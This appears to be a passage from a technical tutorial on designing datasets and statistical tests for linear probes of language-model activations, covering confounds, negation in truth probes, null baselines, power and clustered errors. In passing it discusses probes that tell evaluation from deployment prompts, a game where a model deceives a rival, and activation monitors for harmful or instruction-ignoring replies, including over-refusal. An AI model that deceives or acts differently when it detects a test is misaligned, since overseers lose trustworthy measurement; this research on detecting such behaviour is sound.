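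Combining the two designs would add the condition that Devbunova's lacks, ShareGPT text in an evaluation context. The researcher could precede each user message with a sentence saying that it is a test item, or with an equally long sentence saying that a user sent it, and compare the two versions. If the test sentence moves the crossed probe's score towards evaluation, the probe responds to context even when the source is fixed. If the probe classifies both versions as deployment, the source explains the earlier results at least as well as context does, although the probe might still respond to subtler signs of a test. To check for an effect of authorship, the researcher could have DeepSeek rewrite benchmark questions as casual messages. A probe that associates DeepSeek's style with deployment would misclassify them.

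### Negated statements

Affirmative statements about cities are true exactly when the city and the country belong together, so they cannot separate truth from this pairing, which is the natural XOR in Marks's experiment. Negated statements separate them, because "The city of Paris is not in France" is false even though Paris and France belong together.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that truth probes fail on negated sentences. Their probes were small neural networks trained on late-layer activations of a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. Accuracy was 81% to 83% on scientific facts and 37% to 41% on their negations, depending on the layer. They concluded that the probes had learned some other feature that correlates with truth in affirmative statements. Adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, along with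 the affirmative versions of the facts, raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%. This small gain is not very surprising, because the training data also included about 16,000 affirmative statements, so a probe that ignored negation would still have been right on about 97% of it.

Marks and Tegmark explained such reversals by a feature whose correlation with truth changes sign between datasets. One candidate is the text's probability. In LLaMA-2-70B, the probability of a statement about a city correlated with its truth at 0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for negated ones, because "France" is a likely word even after "Paris is not in". *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposed that models have a general truth direction and a second one whose relation to truth reverses under negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes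 the two. Using both directions, *Truth is Universal* classified simple statements with 94% accuracy.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* found a nearly complete reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction computed from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. A direction computed from both kinds of statement had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated facts. The true-minus-false directions for the two kinds had a cosine of −0.415. If the truth and association directions are perpendicular, the margin formula from the banana dataset, with "belongs together" in place of the XOR, implies that the model encoded association about 1.6 times as strongly as truth at that layer.

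### Is the fault in the probe, the layer or the model?

Levinstein and Herrmann attributed the failure to the probes, but Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attributed it to the model. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same six topics. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. The kind of probe made little difference in all but the weakest models. These results are good evidence that the probes were not the main cause, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success and used only one layer per model.

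Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the test at every layer in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10 and recovered in the middle layers. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, and the general direction explained about 10%. The two were equal by layer 12, and the general direction explained more after that.

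Bao and colleagues used layer 12 for the 8-billion-parameter base model. The change may have been only half complete at that layer, which would explain the model's partial success, and a deeper layer might have done better. But the layer cannot be the whole explanation. Levinstein and Herrmann still found reversals in the last layer and two others near it, and the reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B occurred halfway through the model. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how the layer at which recovery occurs changes with model size.

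The newest evidence suggests that some models make the same mistake in their answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, probes could decode the truth of every negated statement, but a probe trained on simple affirmative statements scored the false ones higher than the true ones. Apertus's own answers also tended to be reversed, and OLMo 2's were only weakly related to truth. Later training corrected the answers. The paper did not test whether the models' wrong answers matched the probe's output on each statement, so a common cause is plausible but unproven.

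These results are all consistent with a model encoding both association and truth, in proportions that depend on the model and the layer. As with the banana prompts, a probe trained on only one kind of statement mostly picks up whichever is stronger. Of these factors, the designer controls only the dataset. A model may also have a general truth direction even when a probe fails to transfer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statement in Llama-3.3-70B, but a probe trained on all the kinds did well on each.

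For datasets that aren't meant to study negation, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* recommends making a statement false by changing a content word, as in "The Sun is a planet", instead of inserting "not". This avoids adding a token and keeps negation from varying with the label. But it doesn't separate truth from word association, so the dataset still needs some negated statements, with equal numbers of true and false ones.

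### When there are too many properties to cross

A fully crossed design with k two-valued properties needs 2^k cells. The label and the eight confounds in the table make nine properties, so the design would need 512 cells. With 20 prompts in each cell, the dataset would have 10,240 prompts, and many cells would be hard to fill with sensible text.

Partial crossing uses a chosen subset of the cells. With context, format and length, for example, four of the eight cells are enough to balance format and length under each label:

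| Context | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Benchmark | Long |
| Evaluation | Casual | Short |
| Deployment | Benchmark | Short |
| Deployment | Casual | Long |

Neither format nor length alone predicts the context here, but together they predict it perfectly. The prompt is an evaluation exactly when a benchmark format goes with a long text or a casual format with a short one. If the model encodes the XOR of format and length, a probe can use that instead of the context. Statisticians call the label "aliased" with this combination. Larger designs can prevent any pair of properties from being aliased with the label. For nine properties, a standard choice of 32 of the 512 cells ensures that only combinations of three or more can match the label.

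Randomising takes even less work. The designer draws each property at random for every prompt, independently of the label, so any correlation between the two is due to chance. In a set of 96 prompts, a chance correlation is typically about 0.1 in either direction, and the largest among 20 randomised properties is likely to be around 0.2. With 1,000 prompts, these figures fall to about 0.03 and 0.07. So in a small set, it is worth computing the correlations and drawing again if one is large.

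*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) combines crossing with randomising. In its game, a model receives a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite. The design crosses the bit with the listener's role and draws new letters to stand for 0 and 1 in every trial, so the letter of the answer reveals neither the bit nor the role. On ally trials, the true bit always equals the answer the model should give. In a Gemma-2-9B model trained to play the game, a probe fitted only to ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000. Without the crossed data, someone might have concluded that the model hid or discarded the truth.

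The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from crossing. Devbunova's comparison has the same problem, because the crossed probe was trained on two additional cells. A fair test would use the same number of prompts in the crossed and uncrossed datasets.

Designers can't assign some properties freely. For instance, they can't make an old exam question come from a chat log. The remaining option is held-out variation, or training on some sources, topics or formats and testing on others. This can reveal a confound, though it doesn't remove it. The evidence is clearer if the cue is reversed in the test data, because a probe that depends on the cue then falls below chance, as the classifier trained on TruthfulQA did. If the cue is only absent, the probe falls to chance, which could also happen because the new prompts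 are hard.

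## Comparing the result with random labels, random networks and irrelevant edits

Even in a dataset without confounds, a high score means little until the researcher knows what score the same analysis would give if there were nothing to find. In GPT-2 XL, a linear probe can fit almost any assignment of labels to the running example's 48 training prompts, because each activation has far more than 48 entries. Test scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to the claim being tested.

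A null baseline is the result the same analysis gives when the claimed effect has been deliberately removed. How to remove it depends on which alternative explanation is being tested. Shuffling the labels tests for chance patterns, randomising the network tests for information that was already in the words, and making irrelevant edits tests whether the model reacts to any change in the text.

### Random labels

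A permutation test estimates how well a probe would do if the labels had nothing to do with the activations:

1. Run the whole analysis with the real labels and record the score T.
2. Shuffle the labels, run the whole analysis again and record the new score.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are B shuffled scores.
4. Compute p = (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as T) / (1 + B).

If none of 999 shuffles reaches T, p is 0.001.

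A comparison with shuffled labels should repeat every step of the analysis, including the choice of layer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes for the correctness of medical answers. With shuffled labels, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer reached as much as 0.622. The real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77, so the finding holds, but a best-layer score of 0.6 would not have supported it, because shuffled labels can score that high. *Excess Separability* (2026) accounts for this by taking the highest score over layers within every shuffle.

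Related prompts must also be shuffled as a group. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) gives all prompts about one scenario the same relabelling and repeats the choice of regularisation for every shuffle. In the running example, this means tossing a coin for each word set and, on heads, swapping the "true" and "false" labels in all its prompts. Shuffling prompts individually would put the word "true" under both labels, so a probe that only recognises words would easily score higher than the shuffled baseline. Six word sets allow only 64 relabellings, and swapping every set gives the same score as swapping none, so p cannot fall below 2/64, or about 0.03.

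Minimal pairs cause a further problem for the difference in means. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) reversed a random selection of 128 prompt pairs and recomputed the direction, repeating this 320 times. Of the new directions, 25.3% had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. If the pairs all differ along roughly the same line, averaging their differences with random signs gives a short vector that still lies near that line. AUROC ignores the vector's length, so it can score very well on real test labels. Adding pairs does not automatically help. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines alongside the p-value. Directions drawn at random from the whole space avoid the problem, but they are almost perpendicular to the real direction, so they are easy to beat.

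### Control tasks and selectivity

Random labels can also measure how much a probe memorises. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. Nothing about grammar helps with this task, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

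| Activations | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The neural network probe gains 0.1 points on the real task but can memorise nearly everything, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, then the usual way to limit such probes, did not reliably help.

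Critics questioned what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) pointed out that a lookup table solves the task, and that fixing one tag per word removes the ambiguity of real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy drops substantially when the activations come from a random model, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to encode the labels given the activations, and argued that this avoids having to tune the probe. Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same activations, since it can rise from one layer to another just because words become harder to recognise.

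In the running example, a control task would divide the 12 label words into two random groups, for example by putting "true", "incorrect" and "fake" in the same group. If a probe learns this grouping as well as the real one, its success on the new template shows only that it recognises words. The held-out word sets already guard against this, because a random grouping has no right answer for new words.

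### Random networks

A permutation test shows only that the labels and the activations are related. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026), even an untrained network scored higher with the real labels than with any shuffled set. Its activations still depended on its input, so they could carry information the network had not learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Similarly, the paper shows that a probe on the activations of a randomly initialised BERT, a language model from 2018, predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

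The proposed remedy is to keep the model's architecture, randomise its weights many times, and run the same analysis on each copy. The p-value formula is the one above, with random networks in place of shuffled labels. Twenty copies are enough to get a p-value below 0.05.

The paper tried this with 100 random networks on three standard probing results:

- For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks.
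- For part of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.
- For the coordinates of places in Pythia-160m, the researchers kept the trained word embeddings and randomised everything after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, and the trained model's last layers did clearly better than that.

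A random network is a weak comparison for many claims. Beating it shows that training contributed something, but a trained model also represents formality and topic better than a random one, so a probe that reads a confound can pass. The test is especially easy to pass when the probe is tried on new words, because the random embeddings of "true" and "right" have nothing in common. Keeping the trained embeddings, as in the Pythia test, makes the test harder. Other options are to reset a single block of layers, use a partly trained checkpoint, or shuffle the trained weights, as Marks did to test whether XORs arise by chance.

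Failing the test does not show that the information is missing either. *Dead Salmons* notes that much part-of-speech information is in the token embeddings and survives layers with random weights. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a probe on an untrained network came within 0.3 points of the accuracy of a probe on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 10.8 points lower. The probe on the untrained network probably relied more on word identity.

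Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, uses a text-only baseline as the comparison instead. Its score is the floor, the best score that the full input allows is the ceiling, and the result is the share of the gap that the probe closes:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For the truth datasets of Marks and Tegmark, a classifier using short sequences of letters and words scored 0.97 to 0.99 within the "larger than" and "smaller than" sets, so a probe could score only slightly higher. When trained on those sets and tested on Spanish translations, the classifier scored 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97, closing 94% of the gap between the classifier's score and a perfect score of 1. Probes for a chatbot user's age, gender, education and social status scored 0.94 to 0.98, little better than the text classifier's 0.92 to 0.98, because the role-played conversations had been written to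 reveal these attributes. Garg concludes that such scores can neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user.

### Irrelevant edits

If changing "male" to "female" in a prompt changes a model's answer, the model may be reacting to the patient's gender or just to the fact that the text changed. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not matter. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, which was not a significant difference. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%. That difference of 1.4 percentage points was significant, but much smaller than the 7.4% that a study without the paraphrase baseline would have reported.

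The paraphrases had to match the gender edits in size. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens changed by paraphrasing from 5% to 60%, the share of answers that changed on one triage question rose from 6% to 14%. They therefore measured the fraction of tokens that each gender edit changed and had GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original until the paraphrase changed the same fraction, within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts failed, they used the closest paraphrase that didn't change a larger fraction than the gender edit. In a 58-token question about arm pain, for example, the gender swap changed one token, and the matched paraphrase changed "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense".

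A simpler baseline puts a fixed, irrelevant sentence before the prompt, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." It takes no effort to write, but it is too weak a comparison when the target edit is long. On one question, adding exclamations and words like "really" changed the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's answers significantly more than the fixed sentence did, but not significantly more than a matched paraphrase did.

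The test compares the two edits prompt by prompt. Let d be a measure of how far an edit moves the model's answer probabilities, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. For prompt i,

Dᵢ = d(original, target edit) − d(original, paraphrase)

and the paired t-test divides the mean of D by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of D over the n prompts. As with shared prefixes, pairing makes the estimate more precise.

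Yang and colleagues then reanalysed MedPerturb, a study that had reported that language models' medical triage decisions depend on the patient's gender and writing style. They tested 120 combinations of four edits, three questions, two models and five measures of change. Only five combinations remained significant after correction for multiple tests, all for the expressive style in the smaller model. Resampling the unchanged prompt would have been a poor substitute for paraphrases. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed changes larger than this sampling noise, but in 12 of those the change did not exceed the paraphrase baseline.

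The 115 other results are weaker evidence of no effect than you might expect from their number. The five measures describe the same 24 comparisons, and the test used only 100 patient descriptions. Some paraphrases may also have altered the meaning, which would make a real effect harder to detect. But the method can detect real effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", the gender swap changed 87% of the smaller model's answers, 84 points more than the paraphrase did.

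It also detected a known bias in biographies of professors and nurses. Changing the subject of a biography to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in two Qwen3 models, and the shift was clear because its direction was consistent. Counting changed answers would have made the bias look negligible, because the gender swap changed the chosen profession only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did.

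### Adapting the method to activations

Yang and colleagues measured only outputs. The procedure below adapts their method to activations, though two studies have used related comparisons. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) compared Llama-3.2-3B's activations for one word used in two senses. In the middle layers, the median distance was 0.546, against 0.223 for matching words in reordered sentences. Word order therefore doesn't explain the larger distance, but other differences in context might. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) found that a question's activation was closer to that of a paraphrase than to that of a question that shared more words with it but was about something else.

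For the prompt "The card says true and the sign says banana.", the edits could be:

| Edit | Example | What a large shift would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "true" → "false" | The direction may represent the label |
| Paraphrase in the same slot | "true" → "correct" | The direction tracks the particular word |
| Paraphrase elsewhere | first "says" → "reads" | The direction responds to any rewording |
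| Unrelated concept | "banana" → "shed" | The direction also tracks the distractor |
| Irrelevant sentence | "It rained on Monday." at the start | The direction depends on context or position |

The comparison then goes as follows:

1. Write all the edits for every prompt. Apart from the added sentence, each should change the same number of tokens as the target edit.
2. Hold out one word set and fit the direction θ on the others. Otherwise the target edit has an unfair advantage, because θ was fitted to that very change.
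3. Record the activation at the full stop before and after each edit, and compute the shift θ · (after − before).
4. Give the target shift a positive sign if it goes the expected way. Use the absolute value for the other edits, which have no expected direction.
5. Average the shifts within each word set, subtract the average for one type of irrelevant edit from the average for the target edit, and run the paired test on these differences. Repeat this for each type of irrelevant edit.
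6. Measure the target edit along unrelated directions too, such as fruit versus building, dividing each shift by the gap between that direction's own two classes. If "true" → "false" moves this score as far as it moves the truth score, the edit disturbs the activation in general.

Suppose the target shifts for the six word sets are 2.1, 1.8, 2.4, 1.9, 2.2 and 1.6, and the paraphrase shifts are 0.6, 1.1, 0.4, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The differences average 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.46, so t = 1.3 / (0.46/√6) = 6.9, which is above the one-sided 5% threshold of about 2.0 for six differences.

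Activation shifts should only be compared within the same layer. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found that paraphrases have dissimilar activations in early layers and similar ones in middle layers, so a paraphrase baseline measured at one layer can't be relied on at another.

A random baseline can also fail when one dimension dominates the variance of the activations. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a null baseline of random directions with the same covariance as the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, one dimension held 59% of the variance, so nearly all the random directions pointed along it, and no real direction could be distinguished from them. The main remedy is to divide each dimension by its standard deviation.

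Researchers can check whether a read-out position is suitable by using a positive control, a property the model is known to represent. At the last token before OLMo-3's reply, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of a direction lay within a space built from moral concepts. Directions for other moral concepts scored 0.40 to 0.47, all below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). A low score at that token therefore could not show that a direction was unrelated to morality. Likewise, if a positive control in the banana dataset shifts the full stop's activation no more than a paraphrase does, the researcher should choose another position before concluding anything about truth.

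Step 4 uses absolute values, so upward and downward shifts do not cancel. This makes the test strict, and a small but consistent effect, like the gender effect in the biographies, could fail it. The researcher should also report the average signed shift for every edit. If paraphrases move the score up as often as down, while changing "true" to "false" almost always moves it down, the direction responds to the label even though single paraphrases sometimes move the score further.

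## How many prompts are enough

A linear probe can fit almost any labelling of its training prompts, so only held-out prompts count as evidence. Held-out prompts that share a template or a word provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated prompts. For example, 500 prompts made from ten templates, with 50 prompts each, can provide as little evidence as 32 unrelated prompts.

### Why training accuracy is uninformative

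A linear probe on activations with d entries has d + 1 adjustable numbers, the d entries of w and the constant b. To give each prompt a chosen score y, the probe must satisfy one equation per prompt, w · x + b = y. With up to d + 1 prompts in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), these equations have a solution for any choice of scores, so the probe can separate the prompts under any labelling. In two dimensions, a line can separate three such points under any labelling. With four points, some labellings cannot be separated by a line, as the XOR in the banana dataset showed.

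LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 entries, so a probe can fit 100 prompts perfectly even if coin tosses decide the labels. Training on thousands of prompts would not change this. For p prompts in general position and N = d + 1, *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives the approximate share of labellings that a linear probe can fit:

½ [1 + erf(N√(2/p) − √(p/2))]

Here erf is the error function, which rises from −1 to 1. With N = 5,121, the share is 99% at 10,000 prompts, 50% at 10,242 and 0.6% at 10,500.

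The difference in means has the same problem, even though computing it doesn't involve solving equations. Suppose that 100 activations are pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of the 5,120 entries, and that a random half get each label. Each activation contributes a fiftieth of its own class mean, which shifts its score by about 5,120/50 = 102 towards its own class. The other 99 activations add noise with a standard deviation of only about 14. The training prompts therefore score around +102 or −102, matching their random labels perfectly, while new prompts score around 0. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which weakens this effect but does not remove it.

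### What 20 test prompts can detect

Suppose a probe classifies 15 of 20 held-out prompts correctly. The chance of doing at least that well by guessing is

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 0.021

where the numerators count the ways to get 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 or 20 right. For 14 correct answers the chance is 0.058, so 15 is the lowest score that is significant at the 5% level (one-sided). Whether a good probe is likely to reach that score is a question of statistical power, the chance that a test detects an effect that really exists:

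| Test prompts | Correct answers needed | Power if true accuracy is 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 42% | 80% |
| 40 | 26 | 32% | 81% | 99% |
| 100 | 59 | 62% | 99% | over 99.9% |

With 20 prompts and a pass mark of 15, a probe that is right 70% of the time fails more often than it passes, so a failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a similar point about safety tests, and measures the weight of a result by its likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. A score below 15 has a probability of 58% if the probe's true accuracy is 70%, and 98% if the probe is at chance. The ratio is 0.6, so if the two hypotheses were equally likely before the test, 70% accuracy still has a probability of 37% after a failure.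 With 100 prompts, a score below 59 would give a ratio below 0.01, which is strong evidence against 70% accuracy.

An interval shows how uncertain an accuracy is. The usual 95% interval is a ± 1.96 √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the measured accuracy and n the number of prompts. If all the answers are correct, its width is zero, which would mean complete certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 test results with 3 to 100 questions each, to see how often such intervals contain the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer it did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also contained the true value too rarely. The researchers recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

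[a + z²/(2n) ± z √(a(1 − a)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 15 correct answers out of 20, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for accuracy runs from 53% to 89%. For the eight prompts in the running example that have both a new template and new words, a perfect score gives an interval from 68% to 100%. This second interval is too narrow because the eight prompts share one template and two word sets.

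With minimal pairs, one can also use a sign test, which checks only whether the difference within each pair goes in the expected direction. If there is no effect, the chance that all n independent pairs go in that direction is 1/2ⁿ. This is 0.063 for four pairs and 0.031 for five, so significance at the 0.05 level requires at least five pairs, or eight if one goes the other way. If each of the running example's six word sets counts as one pair, all six must go in the expected direction to reach that level.

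A test that uses the size of each difference usually has more power than one that only counts changed answers. Yang and colleagues simulated effects of known size in their experiments on edited prompts. Tests on the shift in answer probabilities could reliably detect moderate effects, while tests on the number of changed answers detected them barely more often than the 5% expected by chance. This is because a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.85 does not change the answer. For the same reason, it is better to analyse a probe's raw scores than its accuracy.

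### Why 500 prompts can be worth 32

All of this arithmetic assumes independent test prompts. If a probe misreads one prompt made from a template, it will probably misread others from the same template. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this similarity. It is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between templates. With m prompts per template, the variance of the average is larger than for independent prompts by a factor known as the design effect:

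1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 10 templates with 50 prompts each and a within-template correlation ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 500 prompts carry as much information as 500/15.7 ≈ 32 independent ones. Suppose the probe is right on 60% of the 500 prompts. An analysis that treats them as independent gives a p-value of about 0.000004, but with 32 effective prompts the p-value is about 0.13.

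Making more prompts from the same templates barely helps. As m grows, the effective number of prompts approaches the number of templates divided by ρ, here 10/0.3 ≈ 33. If the 500 prompts instead came from 100 templates with five prompts each, the effective number would be 227.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by putting different names and numbers into templates. The correlation within a template was about 0.74 for the small mathematics model that Qiu tested. The model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation was only about 0.04 for programming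 tasks from the same software repository, so it has to be estimated for each kind of dataset.

For minimal pairs, the relevant ρ is that of the differences within pairs. A template that raises the scores of both prompts equally does not change the difference, so templates matter to the extent that changing "true" to "false" has a larger effect in some than in others.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

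For years, psychologists tested whether an effect would hold for new participants, then drew conclusions about new words. Herbert Clark named this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) illustrates it with a thought experiment in which two researchers ask whether people handle nouns better than verbs. There is no real difference, but each researcher picks a fixed list of words, and the nouns happen to be easier in one list and the verbs in the other. With enough participants, both researchers get significant results that contradict each other.

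In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson used simulations to measure how often such analyses produce false positives. They looked at two standard tests, one that averages over words and compares participants, and one that averages over participants and compares words. In extreme cases, each test gave at least ten times as many false positives as intended.

Ball and colleagues found the same kind of problem in GPT-4. They asked it to count how often "mango" occurred in lists of 20 words, each either "mango" or "peach". It was right in 48.2% of 500 trials, with the usual margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Accuracy was 29.6% with "airedale" and "aspidistra" in place of the fruits, and 76.2% when the list came before the question instead of after it. The 500 trials therefore gave a poor estimate of how well GPT-4 counts, although they measured its accuracy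 precisely for one wording and one pair of words.

Random prefixes and extra prompts per template correspond to the participants in an experiment. Warstadt and colleagues assumed that 1,000 pairs were enough to limit random noise in each BLiMP set. That many pairs is enough to measure a model's accuracy on one type of pair, with a margin of error of at most about 3 percentage points. But the precision of an estimate for the same grammatical rule in other types of sentence depends on how many types the dataset covers.

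### Standard errors for grouped prompts

The simplest remedy is to average the results within each group and treat each average as one data point. The test on six word sets at the end of the previous section did this, and the method suits any dataset with equal numbers of prompts per group.

Clustered standard errors do much the same for groups of unequal size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula for n results s in groups c, with an overall mean s̄:

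SE = √[SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)]

SE₀ is the standard error calculated as if all results were independent. The sum runs over every pair of results in the same group. If the results in a group tend to be above or below the mean together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times SE₀. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in ten languages, it was 1.88 times SE₀. That implies a ρ of about 0.28, so the 0.3 in the example above is not extreme.

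*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that computes clustered standard errors from a table of individual results. Another option is to resample whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of the same question are not independent. It cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

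Resampling whole templates and using clustered standard errors both require a fair number of groups. When Qiu resampled whole templates, the 95% intervals contained the true score 93% of the time with 20 templates, but only 85% with ten. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow on small datasets. In their simulations, only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own accuracy worked at every size. Qiu instead estimates ρ from other data, such as a pilot study, and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% on the grouped mathematics problems.

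The running example has two overlapping groupings, since every word set appears in every template. A mixed model handles both at once. For template t and word set w, it can take the form

score = β₀ + β₁ · label + u_t + v_t · label + u_w + v_w · label + noise

β₁ is the average effect of the label. The u terms let each template and word set raise or lower all its scores, and the v terms let the effect itself differ between them. Leaving out the v terms brings Clark's fallacy back, because the model then assumes that the effect is the same for all words and templates. Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, argues for models of this type over the older practice of running one test by participant and another by word. But they cannot make up for a lack of groups. Four templates give a very rough idea of how much templates vary, whichever method a researcher uses.

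### Searching over 40 layers

LLaMA-2-13B has 40 layers. A researcher who tests a probe for a feature at every layer and reports the best result has run 40 tests. If the tests were independent and no layer represented the feature, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so 40 tests lower it from 0.05 to 0.00125. With 20 test prompts, 17 correct answers have a p-value of 0.00129, slightly above the threshold, so the probe needs 18. A probe with a true accuracy of 80% gets at least 18 right only 21% of the time, whereas it would pass 80% of the time if only one layer were tested. A sign test needs ten pairs that all agree, instead of five.

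Bonferroni is stricter than necessary here, because neighbouring layers have similar activations, so tests on them tend to pass or fail together. A permutation test that takes the best layer's score in each shuffle accounts for this. Alternatively, you can choose the layer using one set of templates and words, then run a single test on the held-out ones. This uses some prompts to choose the layer, but it keeps the threshold at 0.05, and the search over layers doesn't inflate the held-out accuracy.

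Other choices multiply the number of tests in the same way. Forty layers, three read-out positions and two kinds of probe make 240 tests. Even a few tests can mislead. As a control, Yang and colleagues added one year to a patient's age and asked a model whether the patient was male. The extra year should have made no difference, but one of their five measures of change was significant, with a p-value of 0.046.

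### How much training data a probe needs

The number of training prompts affects a probe's quality, and the number of test prompts determines how precisely that quality can be measured. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) is the most thorough study of training size. Checkervarty trained each probe to monitor chatbot conversations for one of three concepts: whether the situation is high-stakes, whether the reply could harm a person, and whether the reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty trained probes on 10, 30, 80, 110, 170, 350 or 590 of these conversations, with eight random draws at each size, and tested them on 14 held-out datasets containing 6,462 conversations in total.

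Each dataset contained one kind of conversation. For the high-stakes concept, these included medical transcripts and records of an AI using software tools. For the instruction concept, each kind showed a different failure, such as refusing a harmless request, contradicting a supplied document or answering an earlier question again. In the main experiment, the prompt to the writing models described all of these kinds.

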